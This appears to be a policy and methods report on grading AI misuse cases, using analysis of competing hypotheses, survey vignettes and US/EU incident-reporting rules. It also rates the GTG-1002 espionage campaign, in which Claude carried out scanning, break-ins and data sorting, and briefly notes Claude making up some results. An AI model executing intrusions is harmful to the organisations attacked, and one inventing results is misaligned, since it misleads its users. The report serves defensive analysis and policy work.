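Suppose an analyst wants to know what GTG-1002 would have achieved without an AI model. The first of ACH's eight steps is to list hypotheses that cover every possibility without overlapping. Here, the hypotheses are that the group would have run the same campaign at the same pace, a slower or smaller one, or none.

The analyst then lists the evidence and scores each item against each hypothesis, giving −1 if the item is inconsistent with the hypothesis and −2 if it is highly inconsistent. Evidence that fits a hypothesis, however well, adds nothing to its total. Heuer designed the method this way because he thought analysts tended to collect support for the explanation they already favoured. The facts below come from Anthropic, and the scores are illustrative.

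| Evidence | Same campaign | Slower or smaller | No campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several requests a second at peak, with several targets handled at once | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude sorted large volumes of stolen data by intelligence value | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The group relied mostly on open-source tools | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The group was well resourced and built its own framework | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
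| A handful of about 30 attacks succeeded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude made up some of its results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **0** | **−3** |

The first two facts count against "same campaign" because people without AI would probably have needed longer. They are not decisive, since ordinary software can also scan quickly and a large staff could have sorted the data. The next two count against "no campaign" because the group could get its tools without Claude, and people who could build a framework for directing AI agents could probably have broken into some networks themselves.

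In the fourth step, the analyst removes the last three facts because they fit every hypothesis. One is the disputed estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which describes how autonomously Claude worked, not what the group's staff would have managed without it.

The fifth step is to add up the scores. "Slower or smaller" scores best because nothing contradicts it. The analyst then checks how far the result depends on a few critical items. For example, the claim that the group was well resourced is Anthropic's own judgement. Without that row, "no campaign" would rise to −1 and overtake "same campaign", but "slower or smaller" would still come first.

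Finally, the analyst reports the conclusion and lists future observations that could change it. If the group's attacks slowed sharply after Anthropic banned its accounts, "same campaign" would look even less likely. If they continued at the same pace, investigators would need to find out whether the group had switched to another model.

This result does not settle the argument between "incremental" and "escalation". "Slower or smaller" covers both a campaign that takes one week longer and one that reaches three targets instead of thirty. The hypothesis is so broad that hardly any fact could contradict it, and a method that counts only contradictions favours broad hypotheses.

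The analyst could split it into "up to twice as long", "two to ten times as long" and so on, but the published evidence could hardly distinguish between these, because Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude. The matrix has therefore been useful in one way, by showing that the most valuable missing fact is how fast the group worked before it had AI.

If the baseline were what the group could have done with another company's model, the first two rows would no longer count against "same campaign".

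### What the experiments found

Early tests of structured techniques gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. They also describe a 2004 MITRE Corporation experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced this bias only among people with no background in intelligence.

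Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (ACH), tested 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned half to use ACH after a half-day training session. The other half worked however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

Each analyst read about a man captured in an invented region and judged which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, these figures give a 46 percent chance that the man belonged to one tribe, and 31, 15 and 8 percent for the others.

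| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
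| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. One reason may be that it has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. An investigator at an AI company could make the same mistake by concluding that an account belongs to state hackers because it behaves like theirs, without considering how rare state hackers are among abusive users.

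The analysts also gave a separate probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. The ACH group's probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

A test on 50 people cannot rule out a real benefit. ACH could plausibly change the share of people who choose the right tribe by anything from a 24-percentage-point drop to a 29-point rise. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count just the inconsistent evidence, so the experiment measures the effect of an agency teaching ACH, which may differ from the effect of analysts following it exactly. An AI company deciding whether to pay for training needs to know the effect of teaching it.

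Defenders of ACH could also object that real cases do not come with exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence. Its participants, 227 Canadian graduates, judged whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, worded with terms such as "likely", and two informants graded on the Admiralty Code.

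These cases had no correct answer, so Karvetski and Mandel measured consistency. The cases came in mirrored pairs, in which the evidence for "gang member" in one was the evidence for "street artist" in the other. A perfectly consistent person would swap the two probabilities from one case to the other. People using ACH missed this standard by an average of 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance.

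The ACH users were also influenced by informants' claims that were as likely to be false as true. These claims should have had no effect, but they had about 30 percent of the influence of completely reliable ones. Karvetski and Mandel did not measure this in the other group, which may have made the same mistake. The participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from one slide and the task instructions, so trained staff might do better.

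Karvetski and Mandel also summarise two other tests. In a 2019 experiment, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. In the other, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, participants gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before. They also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. The GTG-1002 matrix may make the same error and count one advantage twice, because the request rate and the sorting of data are both signs of saved labour.

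The most favourable recent evidence comes from Artner and colleagues, who examined a small sample of intelligence reports from the CIA and two other American bodies. The minority of reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest. That breadth is a merit, but the techniques may not have caused it, since analysts may choose them for questions that are more open-ended to begin with.

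### Opposite biases and added noise

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that a technique aimed at one bias can push analysts into its opposite. Warnings about overconfidence, for example, would do harm in a team that is already underconfident, as the Canadian forecasters were. Similarly, an AI company that appointed a devil's advocate to attack every verdict of "escalation" might exaggerate less, or it might start to understate serious cases.

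Their other objection is that techniques with many steps can add noise, meaning random variation between analysts or in one analyst's work. Every step requires the analyst to make a choice, often without instructions on how to make it. ACH does not define "consistent", so one analyst may judge how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, while another judges how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. These probabilities can be very different. For example, nearly all state hackers may use open-source tools, even though very few users of those tools are state hackers.

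Small differences in scoring can also change the result. Suppose two more analysts agree with the GTG-1002 matrix about which facts count against which hypotheses. One reserves −2 for near-impossibilities and gives every inconsistency −1, so "same campaign" and "no campaign" tie at −2. The other finds the request rate more telling than the group's resources and gives the rate −2 and the resources −1. "Same campaign" then scores −3 and "no campaign" −2, which reverses the original order. The results here depend on how each analyst interprets "highly", even though the totals look like measurements.

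### The defence of a written record

Supporters of structured techniques can accept much of this and still value the record the techniques leave. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial issues on which analysts want "an audit trail to show what they considered". In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the techniques force analysts to put their reasoning into words and examine other explanations. A reader who can see the steps can also change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds.

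This defence is relevant to threat reports because outsiders cannot inspect the transcripts behind a verdict. A published matrix would at least show them which facts a company relied on and which it set aside.

An audit trail is misleading, however, if the analyst's conclusion did not come from it. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. A reviewer could find these mismatches because the analysts had recorded their matrices. Only 16 of the 25 analysts who worked freely showed enough of their reasoning for the researchers to make the same check. ACH therefore made reasoning easier to audit but not more consistent, which helps only if someone does the audit.

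The record also takes time to produce. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Advocates reply that the effort saves time later, in editing and in getting colleagues to agree. Artner and colleagues also found that the logic behind particular techniques was not always clear in the finished reports, so using a technique does not guarantee transparency.

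### Correcting and averaging probabilities

In the British experiment, simple arithmetic improved the analysts' answers more than ACH did. After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged the adjusted answers.

The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. Here is how it would work for the GTG-1002 question, with three invented analysts.

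| | Same campaign | Slower or smaller | No campaign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A, as given | 30% | 75% | 45% | 150% |
| Analyst A, corrected | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Analyst B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Analyst C | 15% | 50% | 35% | 100% |
| Average of corrected answers | 15% | 60% | 25% | 100% |

The researchers mainly used a slightly different correction, which changes the numbers as little as possible. It subtracts the same amount from each probability, unless that would make one negative. To remove Analyst A's 50 surplus points, each of the three probabilities would fall by about 17 points, leaving roughly 13, 58 and 28 percent.

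The next table shows how far the analysts' probabilities in the tribe experiment were from the correct ones. For comparison, the last row shows the error of someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25 percent.

| Answers | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Analysts using ACH, uncorrected | 26 |
| Analysts not using ACH, uncorrected | 21 |
| All 50 analysts, each corrected | 15 |
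| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 9 |
| 25 percent for every tribe | 13.5 |

Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent cut the average error across all 50 analysts by about a third, from 23 points to 15. Some improvement was almost certain, because the correct probabilities also add up to 100 percent and the analysts' totals were far too high. Even after the adjustment, a typical analyst did slightly worse than somebody who ignored the evidence. Only averaging the estimates of several analysts brought the error clearly below that level.

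Part of the gain from averaging was also automatic. When the researchers averaged random numbers instead of real answers, the error fell by a similar amount, because averages of random numbers settle near 25 percent for each tribe, which was a reasonable guess. But averaging the real answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some knowledge that averaging brought out. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three analysts, so even a small team could benefit.

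Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may reduce the accuracy gained by averaging people's judgements. In the experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, averaged judgements were less accurate after participants used ACH than before, and the difference was greater for larger groups. One reason may be that the technique led many participants to make the same mistake, such as counting correlated clues twice.

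Averaging may not explain every success credited to it. Mandel disputed that the American prediction market outperformed intelligence reports, and doubted that any advantage it had came from the wisdom of the crowd. The tribe experiment had only one set of correct probabilities, so it cannot show which correction would work best on other questions.

### Choosing a method for misuse cases

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is unsuitable for producing a severity grade because it works only on claims that facts can contradict. It could help with the factual questions a grade depends on, such as who ran an operation or what they would have done without the model.

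Even for those questions, the experiments support using only parts of ACH. Listing the alternatives and marking the facts that fit all of them takes little effort. In the British test, analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their conclusions were no more accurate. The scoring rule is harder to justify because it discards supporting evidence and ignores how common each explanation is.

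A company could keep the matrix as a worksheet and replace the total with probabilities. Several analysts would independently estimate the probability of each hypothesis. The company would then correct any set of estimates that did not add up to 100 percent, and publish the average with the range of individual estimates so that readers could see how much the analysts disagreed.

Only the averaging is useful for severity scores. Scores for harm and autonomy do not have to add up to a fixed total, so they cannot be corrected to match one.

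The worksheet might still waste time or add noise. A company could test this with little effort by taking old attribution cases that later evidence has settled, removing the outcomes, and randomly assigning half its analysts to use the worksheet. If those analysts' estimates were no more accurate and no closer to one another than the other half's, the written record would be the only benefit left to justify the extra work.

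## A common rating procedure, worked through

A common procedure for rating AI misuse could use mostly existing methods. Governments already grade cyber incidents on shared scales, survey researchers have a way to compare answers from people who use the same scale differently, and averaging independent ratings is an established method. The shared record described below, with its levels for autonomy and uplift, is a new proposal. No company uses it and nobody has tested it, so its ratings of real cases are only illustrations.

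### How the United States scores cyber incidents

A 2016 U.S. presidential directive set out a six-level severity schema for cyber incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *New Presidential Policy Directive Details U.S. Cyber Incident Response*, the levels run from 0, for an inconsequential event, to 5, for an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure. An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant" and triggers a national response.

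The schema describes the levels but gives no way to calculate them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System to do that. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list the system's eight factors.

| Factor | What it covers | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Loss of services, from none to loss of control over a critical system | The victim |
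| Information impact | Data that the attacker stole, exposed or destroyed | The victim |
| Recoverability | From a predictable recovery to an impossible one | The victim |
| Location | Seven levels, from the outer edge of the business network to safety systems | The victim |
| Observed activity | What the attacker did | CISA, from the method of attack if known |
| Actor | The type of attacker | CISA |
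| Cross-sector dependency | How far other sectors rely on the victim | CISA |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim's services stopped completely | CISA |

Each answer has a score, and each factor has a weight. OSCE's *National Cyber Incident Classification Handbook*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes the result as a weighted average between 0 and 100:

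score = sum of (weight × factor score) ÷ sum of weights

The score then determines a priority level, from "baseline" to "emergency", that corresponds to the schema.

Outsiders know the formula but not the weights. NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official online calculator, uses "notional" settings that differ from the government's own. It also counts an unanswered question as 0, and warns that the score is inaccurate until every question is answered. If all eight factors had equal weight, an incident that scored 60 on each would score 60 overall. With two answers missing, it would score 45, even though no evidence showed it was less severe. A misuse scale therefore has to treat a missing answer differently from an answer of "none".

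The score does not determine the government's judgement either. A draft update of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) calls the schema a "qualitative baseline". Agencies decide an incident's severity by consensus, and if they disagree, the National Security Council decides. The draft still lists a national scoring process as future work, nearly eight years after the notification guidelines took effect.

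The schema's definitions also mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A "medium" incident "may" affect public health or safety, a "high" one is "likely" to have a demonstrable impact, and a "severe" one is likely to have a significant impact. Under a literal reading, an incident with a 20 percent chance of causing many deaths is "unlikely" to affect public health and would be rated "low". A misuse record should therefore keep likelihood in a separate field.

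Britain has used six categories of cyber incident since 2018, with Category 1, a national emergency, as the most severe. The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) bases much of the rating on who the victim is. A serious impact on a large organisation is Category 3, while the same impact on a medium-sized one is Category 4. The categories also cover potential harm, so an attack that poses "a considerable risk" to a large organisation is Category 4. Only the NCSC and law enforcement may assign a category.

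### What carries over to AI misuse

Several features of these systems would suit AI misuse. The American system has the victim choose from a fixed list of answers instead of supplying an adjective, and someone else assesses the actor and the potential impact. Agencies send their best estimate within an hour and correct it later. The system also considers whether separate incidents belong to one campaign, which AI companies would need to do when one group uses many accounts.

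Government scales can sometimes be converted, too. France has published a table matching its levels to the American ones, which works because both countries rate impact. France has one more level because it splits American level 1, near the bottom of the scale, into 1A and 1B.

The American and British systems have no field for the model's contribution. If GTG-1002 had run the same espionage campaign with a large staff and no AI, the damage to its victims would have been the same, and so would any rating based on that damage. That is reasonable for an agency deciding whom to help first, but readers of threat reports also want to know what the model added, so the procedure needs its own fields for autonomy and uplift.

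### A record with separate fields

Each company would complete the same record for every case it publishes.

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Unit rated | One operation by one actor, with its dates and the number of accounts |
| Attribution | The suspected actor and the grounds for suspicion |
| Model contribution | For each stage of the operation: none, advised, produced or executed |
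| Autonomy | A level from 1 to 5 |
| Uplift | Levels from 0 to 3 for time, people and skill, against a named baseline |
| Harm achieved | Confirmed effects, and who confirmed them |
| Likelihood and confidence | A probability range and a separate confidence statement for each disputed claim |
| Not visible | What the company could not see, and which ratings this affects |

"Advised" means the model answered questions, "produced" means it wrote text or code that people then used, and "executed" means it carried out the step itself. Hacking and influence operations would need different lists of stages, but the other fields could stay the same.

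The autonomy levels depend on who decides what happens next. Somebody who only sets up a system does not count as directing it.

| Autonomy | Anchor description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model answers questions or drafts material, and people carry out every step |
| 2 | The model carries out single steps, and a person chooses each next step |
| 3 | The model carries out several linked steps before a person decides how to continue |
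| 4 | The model carries out whole stages, and people approve the main moves between them |
| 5 | After the launch, the model runs every stage and no person makes a decision |

Under these definitions, the exploit_agent system reaches level 5 if Google's account is right, even though a person had to install it.

To measure uplift in time, analysts would divide the time the work would have taken under the baseline by the time it took with the model. To measure uplift in people, they would do the same with the number of staff. Skill has no natural ratio, so analysts would need to use descriptions instead.

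| Uplift | Time or people | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 1.2 times | The actor could have done the work equally well |
| 1 | 1.2 to 2 times | The actor did familiar work better, for example with fewer errors |
| 2 | More than 2 and up to 10 times | The actor used a publicly documented method that it could not have managed alone |
| 3 | More than 10 times | The actor used a method that no public source describes |

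Every company would have to rate uplift against a common baseline, which here is the same actor with the best public tools but no AI. Companies could also add other baselines. In the invented email campaign from earlier, the group's uplift in time would be level 3 against its own campaign without AI, level 2 against the best public tools and level 1 against a free model.

These numbers can look more exact than the evidence allows, so the bands are wide, and an analyst who cannot choose between levels can enter a range such as "1–2" or write "unknown". The boundaries are still arbitrary, since ratios of 9.5 and 10.5 get different levels. A company that has estimated the ratio should publish that estimate too.

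The record has no total score, because a total requires weighting the fields, and the weights depend on the reader's purpose. A government can choose weights for its own incidents. A security chief and a regulator would probably want different weights, and each could calculate a total from the separate fields.

### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Even with written descriptions, some companies will rate more strictly than others. Political scientists and health researchers have faced the same problem in surveys. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a correction based on anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Every respondent rates these people and themselves on the same scale.

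In one test, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say five invented people who lacked clean drinking water had. One of them, Moses, could not vote and suffered in silence. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the five, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

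Companies could make their ratings easier to compare by also rating a shared set of invented misuse cases. Suppose two companies rate autonomy from 1 to 5 but have not agreed on what the levels mean. Each company rates one of its own cases and the same two invented examples. In the milder example, a model scans a network when a person tells it to. In the more serious one, the model surveys the network and picks a weak point by itself, then waits for approval.

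| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Milder shared example | 1 | 4 |
| More serious shared example | 2 | 5 |
| The company's own case | 3 | 4 |
| Corrected position | 5 | 2 |

King and colleagues' simplest correction replaces the raw rating with a position relative to the examples. With two examples, there are five positions:

1. below the milder example
2. equal to the milder example
3. between the two
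4. equal to the more serious example
5. above the more serious example

Company A rated its case above both examples, so the case gets position 5. Company B rated its case equal to the milder example, which is position 2. Company A's case therefore ranks higher, although its raw rating of 3 is lower than Company B's 4.

The positions show only the order of the cases, so Company A's case could be slightly or far more autonomous than the serious example. Using more examples gives more positions. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, and five would give 11. But more examples help only if raters can tell them apart. If a third company rated both examples and its own case 3, its case could be anywhere from position 2 to position 4.

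Company B also rated the more serious example a 5, the top of its scale. It would have to give a fully autonomous attack the same rating, and the correction would treat the two as equal. The shared examples should therefore include some at the top of the scale, and the anchor descriptions should discourage raters from giving a 5 to less severe cases.

### When the correction fails

The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that raters apply the same standards to the examples as to their own cases. Vignette equivalence means that all raters understand an example as showing the same amount of the same thing, even if they give it different numbers.

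Researchers have found violations of response consistency. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) describes an earlier study in which older Americans seem to have judged the invented people as if those people were younger, and so by a higher standard of health than they applied to themselves. After the correction, health implausibly appeared not to decline with age. Grol-Prokopczyk then tested clearer wording on 1,765 Americans. Giving each invented person's age, or prominently describing them as "people your age", appeared to work better than the less prominent instructions in earlier surveys.

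Vignette equivalence can fail when people bring different background knowledge to the same description. In Grol-Prokopczyk's example, respondents in a poor country might consider an obese person healthy because the person has enough to eat, while respondents in a rich country might think of diabetes. Similarly, if a vignette about AI misuse mentioned a stolen government archive, some analysts might rate how independently the model worked and others how much damage the theft did. Each vignette should therefore describe only one dimension, and organisers should check that raters put the vignettes in the same order. If they often disagree on the order, raters are probably interpreting the vignettes differently.

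Unlike most survey respondents, companies have a motive to break response consistency. Suppose Company B's honest ratings were 2 and 3 for the examples and 4 for its own case, putting the case in position 5. By raising the examples to 4 and 5, the company could move its case down to position 2 while still rating it 4. A reader who saw only the corrected result would think the misuse was mild.

A health experiment suggests how to detect whether a company rates its own cases more leniently than those of others. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues asked people to describe and rate their own health, and later showed them vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. An organiser could likewise take cases a company has published, disguise them and send them back among the shared examples. If the company consistently rated the disguised cases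 as more severe than it had rated them openly, it would be applying a softer standard to itself.

### Rating cases together

Vignettes would mainly help with the routine ratings that each company gives its own cases. For a sample of cases, analysts from several companies could rate the same records directly:

1. Each company submits completed records without its own ratings. An organiser removes company names, model names and adjectives such as "unprecedented", then mixes in the shared examples.
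2. Six analysts from different companies rate every case alone. Nobody rates a case from their own company.
3. The organiser locks the ratings before the analysts discuss them. Afterwards they may submit a second rating, and the organiser keeps both.
4. The organiser publishes the median and all the individual ratings, without the analysts' names.

Famous cases such as GTG-1002 would be hard to disguise from analysts in the field, so a fair test needs cases that the companies have not yet published. The procedure also cannot stop a company from omitting an awkward fact from the record, because the analysts see only what the company submits.

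The individual ratings matter because a median can hide disagreement. If three analysts rate uplift in time at 1 and three rate it at 3, the median is 2, which none of them chose. Six ratings of 2 would give the same median, but in that case readers could rely on it. When the ratings are split, readers should look for the missing fact or unclear definition that divided the analysts.

### Scales that age

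A scale that separates cases well today may not do so in three years. Guru and colleagues found that using AI inside a victim's network distinguished the riskiest accounts, but they expect such use to become normal if current trends continue. If most attacks reach autonomy level 5, defenders will no longer be able to use that level to decide which attacks deserve attention.

If a company raised the standard for a 5 because too many attacks were reaching it, the ratings would show no change even if attacks had become much more autonomous. OSCE recommends that any revision still allow long-term comparison. For AI misuse, a company could divide level 5, much as France divides American level 1, into 5A for attacks on one target and 5B for attacks on many at once, so earlier ratings of 5 would still be valid.

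The shared examples would also show whether raters' standards had shifted. Suppose analysts in 2026 give one example an average of 3, and analysts in 2029 give it an average of 2. If the average for real cases is 3 in both years, attackers have probably become more autonomous, because the later analysts are using a stricter definition of high autonomy. Without the example, someone comparing the two averages for real cases would see no change.

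Uplift ratings are harder to keep consistent over time because fewer and fewer groups will work without AI. Analysts will eventually have no recent campaigns run without AI to use as a baseline, so companies should use the evidence still available to record how fast known groups worked before they adopted AI.

### Two completed records

This example applies the record to GTG-1002 and the Chinese-language phishing group, using published facts. The ratings are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made them. The first table covers the model's contribution at each stage.

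| Stage | GTG-1002 | Phishing group |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | None: people chose them | None seen; the group explored automating this with DeepSeek |
| Surveying targets | Executed, almost without guidance | Produced code and advised on tools |
| Writing messages and tools | Produced attack code | Produced phishing emails and pieces of code |
| Breaking in | Executed, after a person approved | Unknown |
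| Moving through networks | Executed; people approved access to sensitive systems | Unknown |
| Collecting and sorting data | Executed; people approved what to take | Unknown |
| Keeping records for other operators | Executed | None reported |

The next table has the remaining fields. Uplift is measured against the same group with public tools and no AI.

| Field | GTG-1002 | Phishing group |
|---|---|---|
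| Unit rated | One campaign against about 30 organisations, detected in mid-September 2025; start date and number of accounts unknown | One cluster of accounts; dates and number of accounts unknown |
| Attribution | Chinese state-sponsored group; grounds not published | Consistent with work for Chinese intelligence; overlaps with groups that two security firms track |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 on ChatGPT; unknown elsewhere |
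| Uplift in time | 1–3 | Probably 1 |
| Uplift in people | 1–2 | Unknown |
| Uplift in skill | 0–2 | 1–2 |
| Harm achieved | A handful of confirmed break-ins, with data stolen; consequences for the victims unknown | Unknown |
| Likelihood | No range given | No range given |
| Confidence | Not stated | Not stated |
| Not visible | Activity outside Claude, including what other teams did with the access they received | Whether the emails worked, and whether the group automated its phishing |

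The autonomy ratings are the easiest to defend, because people approved GTG-1002's main steps and OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT itself carried out any part of an attack.

The estimate for people comes from Anthropic's figure that human operators contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort. If people had needed to replace all of Claude's work hour for hour, the campaign would have taken five to ten times as much human labour, which is level 2. But ordinary software could have done some of that work under the baseline, so the saving may be smaller. The estimate for time has even less evidence behind it, because nobody has published how fast the group worked before it had AI.

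Neither case reaches level 3 for skill. Anthropic says the group's own development work focused on integrating existing tools, and OpenAI found nothing beyond well-documented techniques. The phishing case could still deserve a 2. The group wrote emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and OpenAI thought fluency and local style were among the main advantages the group sought. If its members could not write good Japanese, ChatGPT gave them a skill they lacked, even though millions of people have it.

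OpenAI's evidence for attribution is also more specific than its cautious wording suggests. One of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that someone had reportedly used to send phishing messages. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI gave no probability for the attribution, but another analyst could estimate one from this evidence.

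### What remains of the "incremental or escalation" dispute

Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when autonomy and skill are rated separately. "Incremental" describes an operation at autonomy level 1 in which OpenAI's model supplied no new method. "Escalation" describes one at autonomy level 4 that also relied on known methods. OpenAI could accept the autonomy rating for GTG-1002, and Anthropic could accept that the campaign stayed below level 3 for skill, without either company withdrawing what it had published.

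The record also lets raters check Anthropic's claim of an escalation. Anthropic was comparing against the August 2025 extortion case, which fits level 3 as Anthropic described it in November but could be level 4 as Anthropic first described it. Independent raters would need the underlying facts to decide. If they chose 3, the scale would show autonomy rising by one level between the cases, but if they chose 4, it would show no rise.

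Part of the dispute comes from missing facts. The 1–3 range for GTG-1002's uplift in time covers both a modest gain and a more than tenfold one, and no rating procedure can narrow it without evidence of how the group worked before it used AI.

People could also agree on every field but disagree about how much each one matters. For example, GTG-1002's autonomy score of 4 converts to 75 points out of 100, and the middle of its skill range, 1 out of 3, converts to 33.3. A reader who gives autonomy 80 percent of the weight and skill 20 percent gets a total of 67, while a reader who reverses those weights gets 42. Both have read the record correctly, but the first might call the campaign an escalation and the second might call it incremental.

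## Who could run a common standard, and what stands in the way

A shared record would need someone to maintain its definitions, collect the ratings and check them. Several governments already require AI companies to report serious incidents, so their rules are a natural place to start, but the American rules leave out nearly all the misuse that appears in threat reports.

### What three American states require

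California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers of the most powerful models must report. Misuse by an outsider would mostly qualify only as harm from a "catastrophic risk", and this has two conditions. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

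- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 falls far short of the law's damage threshold. If all 17 organisations had lost $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the threshold. GTG-1002 might not have qualified even if it had caused billions of dollars in damage, because people approved its main steps. Influence operations are not on the list, regardless of their reach.

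SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that the public could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A company therefore can't dismiss its own model's help by arguing that a rival's free model would have given the same answer. The baseline resembles OpenAI's test of whether a model added anything to public knowledge. But the exclusion covers only information, not work that a model carries out, and the law does not define how much a model must do to "materially contribute" to harm.

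A company has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, but it has no field for severity.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition and four fields. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The state office that receives the reports may consider an incident's "severity" when deciding whether to pass a report to other agencies, but the law includes no method for measuring it.

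An earlier version of the New York law listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among the incidents to report, according to the National Law Review. That phrase might have covered some state-linked hackers. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, omits it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office can still consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to introduce a severity record without a new law. Companies could object that the act is about catastrophic risk and gives the office no authority over ordinary misuse.

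Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses California's definition and New York's 72-hour deadline, and it has no severity scale. It adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its published safety framework, which has to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. They won't have to check how the company grades smaller cases.

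All three states keep the individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting with California in 2027. The threshold is high, so a summary that lists no incidents would not show that state-linked actors had stopped misusing AI.

### What the European Union requires

The European rules cover more. Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission (2025) published the details in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025.

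Under the code, a company must report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model's involvement led directly or indirectly to "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. GTG-1002's confirmed break-ins would probably qualify, whether or not people had approved each step. The failed attempts probably would not, although a company must include related near misses in its final report on a qualifying incident.

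The meaning of "serious" is still open to dispute. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and harm to property or the environment. An espionage operation that copies a few documents might do none of these, unless the documents contain personal data, and an influence operation would be even harder to fit into the list. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not resolve this, because it covers only high-risk AI systems and does not address Article 55.

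The code's reporting deadlines do not work as a severity scale. The Future of Life Institute describes them as depending on how severe the incident is, but a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The deadlines reflect how quickly the authorities may need to act rather than how bad the incident was.

| Rule | Must companies report state misuse short of catastrophe? | Usual deadline | Severity scale |
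|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Generally no | 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Generally no | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Generally no | 72 hours | None |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach or another listed harm | 5 days for a breach | None |

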